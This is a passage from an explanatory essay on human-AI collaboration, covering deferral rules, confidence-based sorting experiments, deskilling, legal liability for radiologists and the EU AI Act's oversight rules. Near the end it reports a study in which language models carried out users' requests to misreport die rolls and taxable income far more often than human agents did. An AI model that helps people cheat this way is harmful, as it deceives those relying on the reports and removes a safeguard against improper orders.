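Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed a version in 2020 that treats "pass" as one more possible answer, alongside "fracture" and "no fracture". The model divides its probability among all three, and training minimises this loss:

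loss = −log P(right diagnosis) − h × log P(pass), where h is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not

With enough data, the model passes a case to the person when the person is more likely to be right than the model's own best diagnosis. Suppose the evidence in an unusual image implies a 70% chance of a fracture, and radiologists are right about such images 81% of the time. The ideal model gives "fracture", "no fracture" and "pass" probabilities in the ratio 70 : 30 : 81, so it passes the image to the radiologist because "pass" has the highest probability. For a routine image the ratio might be 95 : 5 : 86, and the model reports the fracture itself.

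To train such a model, a hospital needs both the right diagnosis and a radiologist's independent judgement for each image. If its radiologists already use the program, the hospital has to collect those judgements separately. A rule learned from one radiologist may also work poorly for another.

People also change over time, though most of these methods assume that they don't. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people checked whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Their individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. A rule trained on the first round would have kept assigning sentences based on their initial accuracy, when sending them more might have improved the results. The hospital therefore has to keep collecting unaided judgements after the system goes live.

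### What no rule can guarantee

A hospital could avoid collecting all this data by following whichever of the two is more confident, but Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this can go wrong even if both are perfectly calibrated. Perfect calibration means that of the wrists to which either gives a 60% chance of fracture, 60% are broken.

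Here is a made-up case with 100 wrists:

| Radiologist's probability | Program's probability | Wrists | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 45 | 25 |
| 60% | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 60% | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 10% | 45 | 0 |

The radiologist and the program are both calibrated. Of the 50 wrists that the radiologist gives a 60% chance of being broken, 30 are broken, and of the 50 that she gives a 10% chance, 5 are broken. The same is true of the program. Each alone judges 75 of the 100 wrists correctly.

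When they disagree, whoever gives 10% is more confident, being 90% sure that the wrist is intact. But all ten wrists they disagree about are broken, so following the more confident of the two gets only 70 right, fewer than either alone. Averaging the two probabilities also gets 70 right. Someone who had seen the table would diagnose a fracture whenever either of them gave 60%, and would get 80 right. Choosing that rule requires knowing how the two sets of judgements relate to each other and to the truth, which neither party's own track record shows.

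The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or no. If a rule is guaranteed never to do worse than the less accurate party, it must in effect always follow the same party. A hospital therefore can't know whether its rule works without checking it against real cases. The theorem doesn't show that simple rules usually fail, because the guarantee has to hold in every conceivable situation.

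The one exception is when one party is calibrated and completely certain, because the other can then safely defer to it. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other only corrects obvious errors, as when a doctor knows about Meehl's broken leg. But people who feel certain often aren't calibrated. In a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), 29% of the statements participants rated as definitely false were true, and 16% of those they rated as definitely true were false.

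### When the two have different strengths

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) divides cases into kinds and assumes that the team's average error on each kind lies between the person's and the AI's. Under this assumption, synergy is possible only if the person is better on some kinds of case and the AI is better on others. It also requires the person to give the AI more weight on some kinds than on others.

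In this example, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease in two equally common kinds of patient. For each kind, the doctor gives three-quarters of the weight to whichever of the two, doctor or algorithm, grades it more accurately. The figures are average errors, measured in grades.

| | Doctor | Algorithm | Doctor using algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller differences: patients of kind 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
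| Smaller differences: patients of kind 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Smaller differences: average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Larger differences: patients of kind 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Larger differences: patients of kind 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Larger differences: average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctor's average error is the same in both halves of the table, and so is the algorithm's. The doctor also uses the advice equally well in both. The team beats the algorithm only in the lower half, where the doctor's and the algorithm's strengths differ more. Synergy is possible even if both do worse on the same kind of case, as long as the gap between their errors varies enough from one kind of case to another.

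In the lower half, however, patients of kind 2 would have been better off with the doctor alone (0.35 against 0.46). Donahue and colleagues prove that a team with synergy can't improve on the unaided person for every kind of patient. At best, some patients gain nothing, because the person handles their cases exactly as before. In the wrist example, perfect sorting keeps accuracy for patients with unusual images at the radiologist's 81%, but if a fifth of the images are missorted, it drops to 78.8%. If those patients mostly belong to one ethnic group or age group, a system that is more accurate overall would be less accurate for that group than the radiologist alone.

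A team can also combine two judgements instead of choosing between them. Mark Steyvers and colleagues published a Bayesian method for this in 2022 and tested it on images that both people and image-recognition programs had classified. In the simplest case, where the two judgements are independent and half of the patients have a fracture, the team can multiply the odds. If a radiologist estimates a 60% chance of a fracture (odds of 1.5 to 1) and a program's estimate is 80% (4 to 1), the combined odds are 6 to 1, or 86%.

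But if both judgements come from the same shadow on the image, multiplying counts the shadow twice. Steyvers and colleagues therefore estimate how closely the two judgements are correlated. They found that a person and an AI together could beat two people or two AIs even if one partner was less accurate, provided the accuracy gap was small enough. The gap can be larger when their judgements are less correlated.

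Software can make that correction, but people don't seem to make it. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study in which radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight and ignored how much it overlapped with their own. The researchers concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, either a person or the AI should decide most cases alone.

### Who should do the sorting?

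The image experiment mentioned earlier showed that people misjudge which images they find hard. The AI was far better than people at deciding whether the AI or the person should label each image. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), the working paper behind the 2022 article, used 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, each with ten possible labels.

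| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People choose which images to give the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI chooses which images to give people | 87.0% |
| Upper limit, if whoever was right always decided | 89.9% |

The AI passed an image to the person if its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. The exact threshold mattered little, since every value between 65% and 81% gave at least 84% accuracy. The person didn't need to be skilled either, as only 3 of the 146 people paired with the AI brought the result below what the AI achieved alone.

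Teaching people the same rule helped much less. When Fügener and colleagues advised participants to keep only the images they felt certain about, the participants delegated 34% of images instead of 13%, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%. Automatically delegating every uncertain image raised accuracy to 77.5%, about the same as the AI alone. In a further experiment, participants saw the right answer after every image and still didn't delegate any better.

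The AI had an advantage because its confidence was informative. Confidence can stop being informative when images differ from the ones the AI learned from, so the researchers repeated the test with blurrier versions. The AI's accuracy fell to 54%, but passing images to people still raised accuracy by nine points with the best threshold.

The 87.0% figure comes from a simulation. Participants in that group classified all 100 images, and the researchers afterwards used their answers only for the images the AI would have delegated to them. No participant worked only on images that were hard for the AI.

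### Automating the confident cases

Agarwal and colleagues tested the same idea on fact-checking and compared it with giving people advice. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. In the first stage, 1,501 participants saw this estimate for every statement they judged, so the researchers could plot participants' accuracy against the AI's estimate.

When the AI put the probability at 50%, so that its own answer was no better than chance, people were right 62% of the time. When the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people who saw it did worse than the AI would have alone. The best policy was therefore to let people decide when the estimate was between 33% and 69%, and to let the AI decide the rest. The researchers then tested this and other policies on new participants.

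| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything, with the estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest without the estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest with the estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

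Times are averages over all statements, including those no person saw. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about raised accuracy by over two percentage points and more than halved the human work, compared with having it advise people on every case. Advice on the remaining cases added almost nothing, because an estimate close to 50% contains little information. Even a statistical model that combined the AI's estimates with people's own ratings reached 75.3% accuracy.

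The experiment also shows that a hospital planning such a policy would need records of how accurate its radiologists are with the program's advice. Participants' unaided accuracy was a poor guide to their accuracy with advice. For statements that the AI rated as probably false, the prediction from unaided accuracy was 61%, but participants who received a simplified form of the advice were right 73% of the time. If radiologists already see the program's probabilities, the hospital could plot their accuracy at each probability and estimate the effect of different thresholds before trying any.

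### Showing people evidence instead of answers

Advice may help more on the hard cases if it gives people something to check. Jain and colleagues built an AI that searched the web for evidence about a sentence. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of its judgments that agreed. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people.

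On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were instead more accurate than the AI, at 71.3% compared with 60.5%. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold and measured the gain on the same sentences.

They then tested nine ways of helping people with the hard sentences. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Only showing the search results with selected quotations clearly helped, raising the average person's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3% without making people less accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong. Using majority verdicts from people who had this evidence brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%.

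Practice may explain some of the last two points, because the people who saw the evidence could have taken part in earlier rounds. In the final round, when the group was more experienced, the evidence no longer helped. The AI's verdicts, shown with its reasoning and confidence, made people less accurate. Sorting without any assistance still reached 90.3%.

### How far the gains shrink as models improve

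Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried sorting by confidence on a much wider range of questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Their 1,886 items included graduate-level science, long reading passages and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. They left out 300 factual questions because GPT-5-mini correctly answered 98.3% of those it was tested on, and used part of the remaining 1,586 items to set the thresholds for sorting.

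On the 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority verdict of untrained people was right 49.9% of the time. The best method for sorting questions between the AI and people reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than GPT-5-mini alone. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small, so it could easily be luck.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so giving each item to whichever of them was right could have reached about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence didn't show which items those were, because it was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the deception questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On 122 of the questions where it was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, compared with 28.4% for unaided people. In the Google DeepMind study, by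 contrast, people were the better judges of such cases. Specialists might have done better than these volunteers on the science questions, but GPT-5-mini was also far from the strongest model of its time.

The wrist example shows why a better AI leaves less to gain. Here the program improves only on unusual images:

| Program right on unusual images | Program alone | Perfect sorting | Gain | Share misdirected that cancels the gain |
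|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90.0% | 92.2% | 2.2 points | 23% |
| 75% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 1.2 points | 14% |
| 80% | 92.0% | 92.2% | 0.2 points | 3% |
| 85% | 93.0% | 93.0% | None | Not applicable |

Both the gain and the room for sorting errors shrink. In the third row, the sorting has to be right about 97% of the time to break even. In the last row, the program is better on both kinds of image, so on accuracy alone the radiologist should read none.

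Agarwal and colleagues estimated how their fact-checking system would perform if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They calculated this from the earlier participants' responses to GPT-4o's estimates and did not test anyone with the new model.

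In theory, a person who combined their own information with the AI's perfectly would always add something. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that this no longer holds if people ignore the overlap between the two. Once the AI is good enough, it then does better alone than with a person using its advice. If the overlap is large, this happens as soon as the AI is more accurate than the person. A radiologist who examines the patient's wrist would therefore stay useful for longer as the AI improves than one who sees only the same image as the AI.

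### People left with only the hard cases

The main practical objection is that a radiologist who sees only the cases the program can't handle may lose practice and context. Bainbridge gave the same warning about operators who take over only when something goes wrong. In the wrist example, sorting helps only because the radiologist scores 81% on unusual images. Half the gain would disappear if that score fell to 75.5%, and all of it at 70%. Trainees might never reach 81% without first seeing thousands of ordinary wrists.

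No experiment described here lasted long enough to test this. Jain and colleagues' raters got better over several rounds, some of which contained only sentences the AI was unsure about. But the raters were beginners, so their improvement is weak evidence about whether specialists might lose skill. Fügener and colleagues suggest that people may find a day of difficult images more stimulating than a day of easy ones, which is possible but also untested.

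Loss of context is easier to deal with. Fractures may be much more or less common among the images the program passes on than in the clinic as a whole, and a radiologist who doesn't know this will misjudge those images. Agarwal and colleagues told participants who worked without the AI's estimates that 57% of the statements they would see were true, compared with 65% overall. A hospital could give its radiologists the same kind of figure and update it whenever the threshold changes.

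To keep radiologists in practice, the hospital could also send them a random sample of routine images. If the radiologist read 5% of the routine images and her diagnosis was final, overall accuracy would fall from 92.2% to 91.8%. The hospital could avoid most of that loss by having a colleague settle any disagreement between her and the program. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the business professor Prasanna Tambe suggests occasionally taking the AI away to keep people in practice. The Swedish breast-screening trial used a more cautious design, in which a radiologist read even the scans with low AI scores.

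Having the radiologist read a random sample of routine images would also reveal some of the program's confident mistakes. In the example, 7.8% of diagnoses are wrong even with perfect sorting, and just over half of these errors are on routine images that no person would otherwise see. Her readings would also supply the up-to-date human judgements that the sorting rule needs. But reading 5% of the routine images would increase her workload by a fifth, so someone would have to decide how large a sample is worthwhile.

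## Who answers for a delegated decision?

The person who signs a decision usually answers for it, even if an AI system in effect made it. According to *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology*, radiologists are responsible for their readings whether or not they rely on AI, and there is little precedent for holding the organisations that deploy or maintain language models liable. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to carry legal responsibility if an AI system caused harm, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

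### Responsibility on paper

Suppose a hospital gives a radiologist two hours to sign 240 wrist reports drafted by an AI program, which leaves her 30 seconds for each, including the time it takes to open the image. If the program misses a fracture, the report still has her name on it. But she could have prevented the mistake only if she had time to look, a way to judge the draft, and permission to change it. Without these, she is responsible on paper but has almost no control over the result. The manager who set the quota and the company that trained the program did not sign the report, but they had more influence over the result than she did.

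### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, tries to give overseers real control. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit, law enforcement and medical devices. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

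- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely, with a stop button or something similar

If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this check for police and border authorities.

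Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own, since warning Skitka's students about it didn't reduce their omission errors. The power to override helps only if the overseer can tell when to use it. Much will depend on how regulators interpret "effectively". They could ask developers to show that overseers catch errors, or they could accept a warning in the manual and a stop button.

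No system has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the delay came partly because the European standards bodies twice missed their deadline for the technical standards developers were supposed to follow.

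The EU AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates until their design changes significantly, according to Modulos, a company that sells AI-governance software. Those intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to a battlefield triage adviser.

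Data-protection law already applies, but to fewer decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

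The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an organisation could have an employee sign whatever the software produces. European regulators said in 2018 that a token sign-off doesn't count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

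### The case for evidence first

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) of the University of Michigan surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argues that they have two flaws. First, people mostly can't do the overseeing that the policies expect of them. Second, because the policies suggest that someone will catch the mistakes, they make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and to avoid blame for the harm.

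Court decisions can rest on the same assumption. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing if they received written warnings about its limits and did not treat it as decisive. The court relied on judges' discretion as the safeguard, although it had no evidence that judges could tell a good score from a bad one. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The police chief blamed poor detective work, which was a fair criticism but drew attention away from whether the department should have been using the software.

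Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The evidence on Green's first flaw, that people can't oversee algorithms, is more mixed than his argument suggests. Most of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment didn't report that their AI had stopped working, but call workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow wrong risk scores than correct ones. These mixed results strengthen the case for his remedy, because if oversight works in one office and fails in another, each agency has to test its own. But trials take months or years, and if the algorithm is better than current practice, people will suffer from worse decisions in the meantime.

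Defenders of human deciders can also reply that, besides catching errors, a person can give reasons, hear an appeal and be held responsible. Reuben Binns of Oxford University argues that individual justice, or judging each case on its own merits, requires human judgement because an algorithm treats people according to patterns in earlier cases.

Appeals are the most convincing part of this reply. Someone reviewing 240 drafts doesn't know which ones are wrong, whereas someone hearing an appeal has a single case and a person with a strong motive to point out the mistake, so she doesn't need unusual vigilance. But appeals only help people who know that something has gone wrong. A rejected loan applicant knows, while a patient whose fracture the program missed may not find out for weeks. The value of appeals also doesn't justify having someone sign every routine decision.

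### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest person, such as the one who signed off on the decision, may take the blame even if they had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, because the blame falls on that person and protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

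In 2018 an Uber test car running self-driving software killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bore some blame because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had left one person to do the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge had warned people can't sustain.

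Some doctors expect to be held responsible even when they rely on an AI's judgement. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought that if a doctor trusted a machine's judgement and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

Real malpractice cases involving AI are too rare to show a pattern, so researchers have used hypothetical ones. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, described a doctor treating ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants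 then rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

| Participants | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI's advice | High dose, as AI advised | High dose, against AI's advice |
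|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

In 2020, Americans rated either dose 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it. Giving the standard dose instead of the high one raised ratings by only 0.68 points. So a doctor whose AI recommends standard care has a strong legal reason to accept, and one whose AI recommends something unusual gains no protection by refusing. By 2023, the AI's recommendation raised American participants' ratings by only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. Tacconelli and colleagues count this as a successful replication. The effect did go in the same direction, but the incentive to follow the AI looks much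 weaker.

Hindsight may explain part of the effect. When the doctor overruled the AI and the patient came to harm, participants could infer that the AI had been right. They may therefore have been penalising the doctor for being wrong rather than for overruling the AI.

A similar penalty appeared when more than 1,300 people judged two imaginary lawsuits against radiologists over missed abnormalities, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. That share was nearly 75% when the AI had found the bleed and 50% when the AI had missed it too. Telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan lowered the share from 50% to about a third when both had missed the bleed.

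These figures give radiologists a reason to follow the AI's flags even when they doubt them. Suppose a program flags 50 scans for bleeding and a radiologist is 98% sure that each is normal. If she overrules all 50 flags, she will miss about one bleed, and if that patient sues, a jury like this one would probably find against her. If she orders further tests for all 50, about 49 patients will have tests they don't need, but they are unlikely to sue. A researcher quoted in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out that those patients bear the anxiety and discomfort, and everyone shares the cost.

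The way a radiologist works with the AI also affects whether jurors find her at fault. In a later experiment with 282 participants, a radiologist again dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found her at fault if she had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, and 53% if she had read it before and after seeing the result. Michael Bernstein, who worked on both studies, told AJMC (2026) that a second reading takes longer but lowers the legal risk. The extra reading may not improve the diagnosis, though, since judging first didn't help the physicians in the heart-sound experiment.

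None of these participants heard rival experts or deliberated for days, as a real jury might. The researchers asked them only about the doctor, so the results don't show whether jurors would have shifted blame to the hospital or the software company if they could. The results do show that jurors can judge doctors more harshly for overruling an AI, which is one part of Elish's argument, but not whether the doctor takes blame that belongs to someone else.

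### Vague instructions and dishonesty

People may also delegate because they want distance from the decision, as some did in Hüholt and Szech's donation experiments. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people will use a machine to cheat for them.

Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

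| Method | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Telling the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same figures. Someone who turns a dial towards profit asks the machine for the same result as someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6", but without explicitly telling it to lie.

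The 15% should be interpreted cautiously because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so 14% of people would have appeared honest if everyone had chosen at random. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues analyzed the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

The form of the instructions seems to matter more than whether they go to a machine or a person. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not clearly request more cheating from a machine than from a person. In a version about declaring income for tax, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and people 85.0%. No participant set a profit dial for a human agent, so a vague order to an employee might have had the same effect as the dial.

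The language models complied with requests for full cheating more often than human agents did. The humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of these requests, even though refusing cost them money, while the models carried out about 60% in the tax version and 95% in the dice version. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, reduced the models' compliance the most. The models were GPT-4 and others of its time, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The dice game also involved only pennies. Still, an organisation loses a safeguard when it replaces an employee who might refuse an improper order with a machine that complies.

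Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. If a hospital manager sets a program to favour speed over caution, a record of that setting would show who made the choice. Without that record, the radiologist who signed the reports may be the only person anyone can identify.

### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs time for each case. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Green*). The data-labelling experiment showed that extra work also discourages corrections, so a hospital should make correcting a draft about as quick as signing it. It should not set a quota that assumes its radiologist will sign nearly all drafts without corrections.

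She also needs evidence that doesn't come from the program. The Allegheny call workers got it from the callers, but the physicians in the heart-sound experiment had only the recording and the AI's answer. For a wrist, it might come from examining the patient, or at least from looking at the original image without the program's markings.

A radiologist needs more than an override button to have authority over a decision. A modest hurdle, such as the supervisor's approval that some Allegheny workers needed, doesn't necessarily stop people from overruling bad advice, but fear of a lawsuit might. Mock jurors were more lenient once they knew an AI's error rate, so a hospital could measure and record how often its program raises false alarms. A radiologist who had overruled a flag could then use those figures to show a court that her decision was reasonable.

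Finally, the hospital should record every override, as Green also recommends for government agencies, and check a sample against later diagnoses. This log can reveal a failing program even when its users don't report it, as most physicians in the heart-sound experiment didn't. A log with no overrides can also reveal a problem. If a program is wrong on 5% of images and a radiologist has signed 1,000 of its reports without changing any, she has signed about 50 wrong diagnoses.
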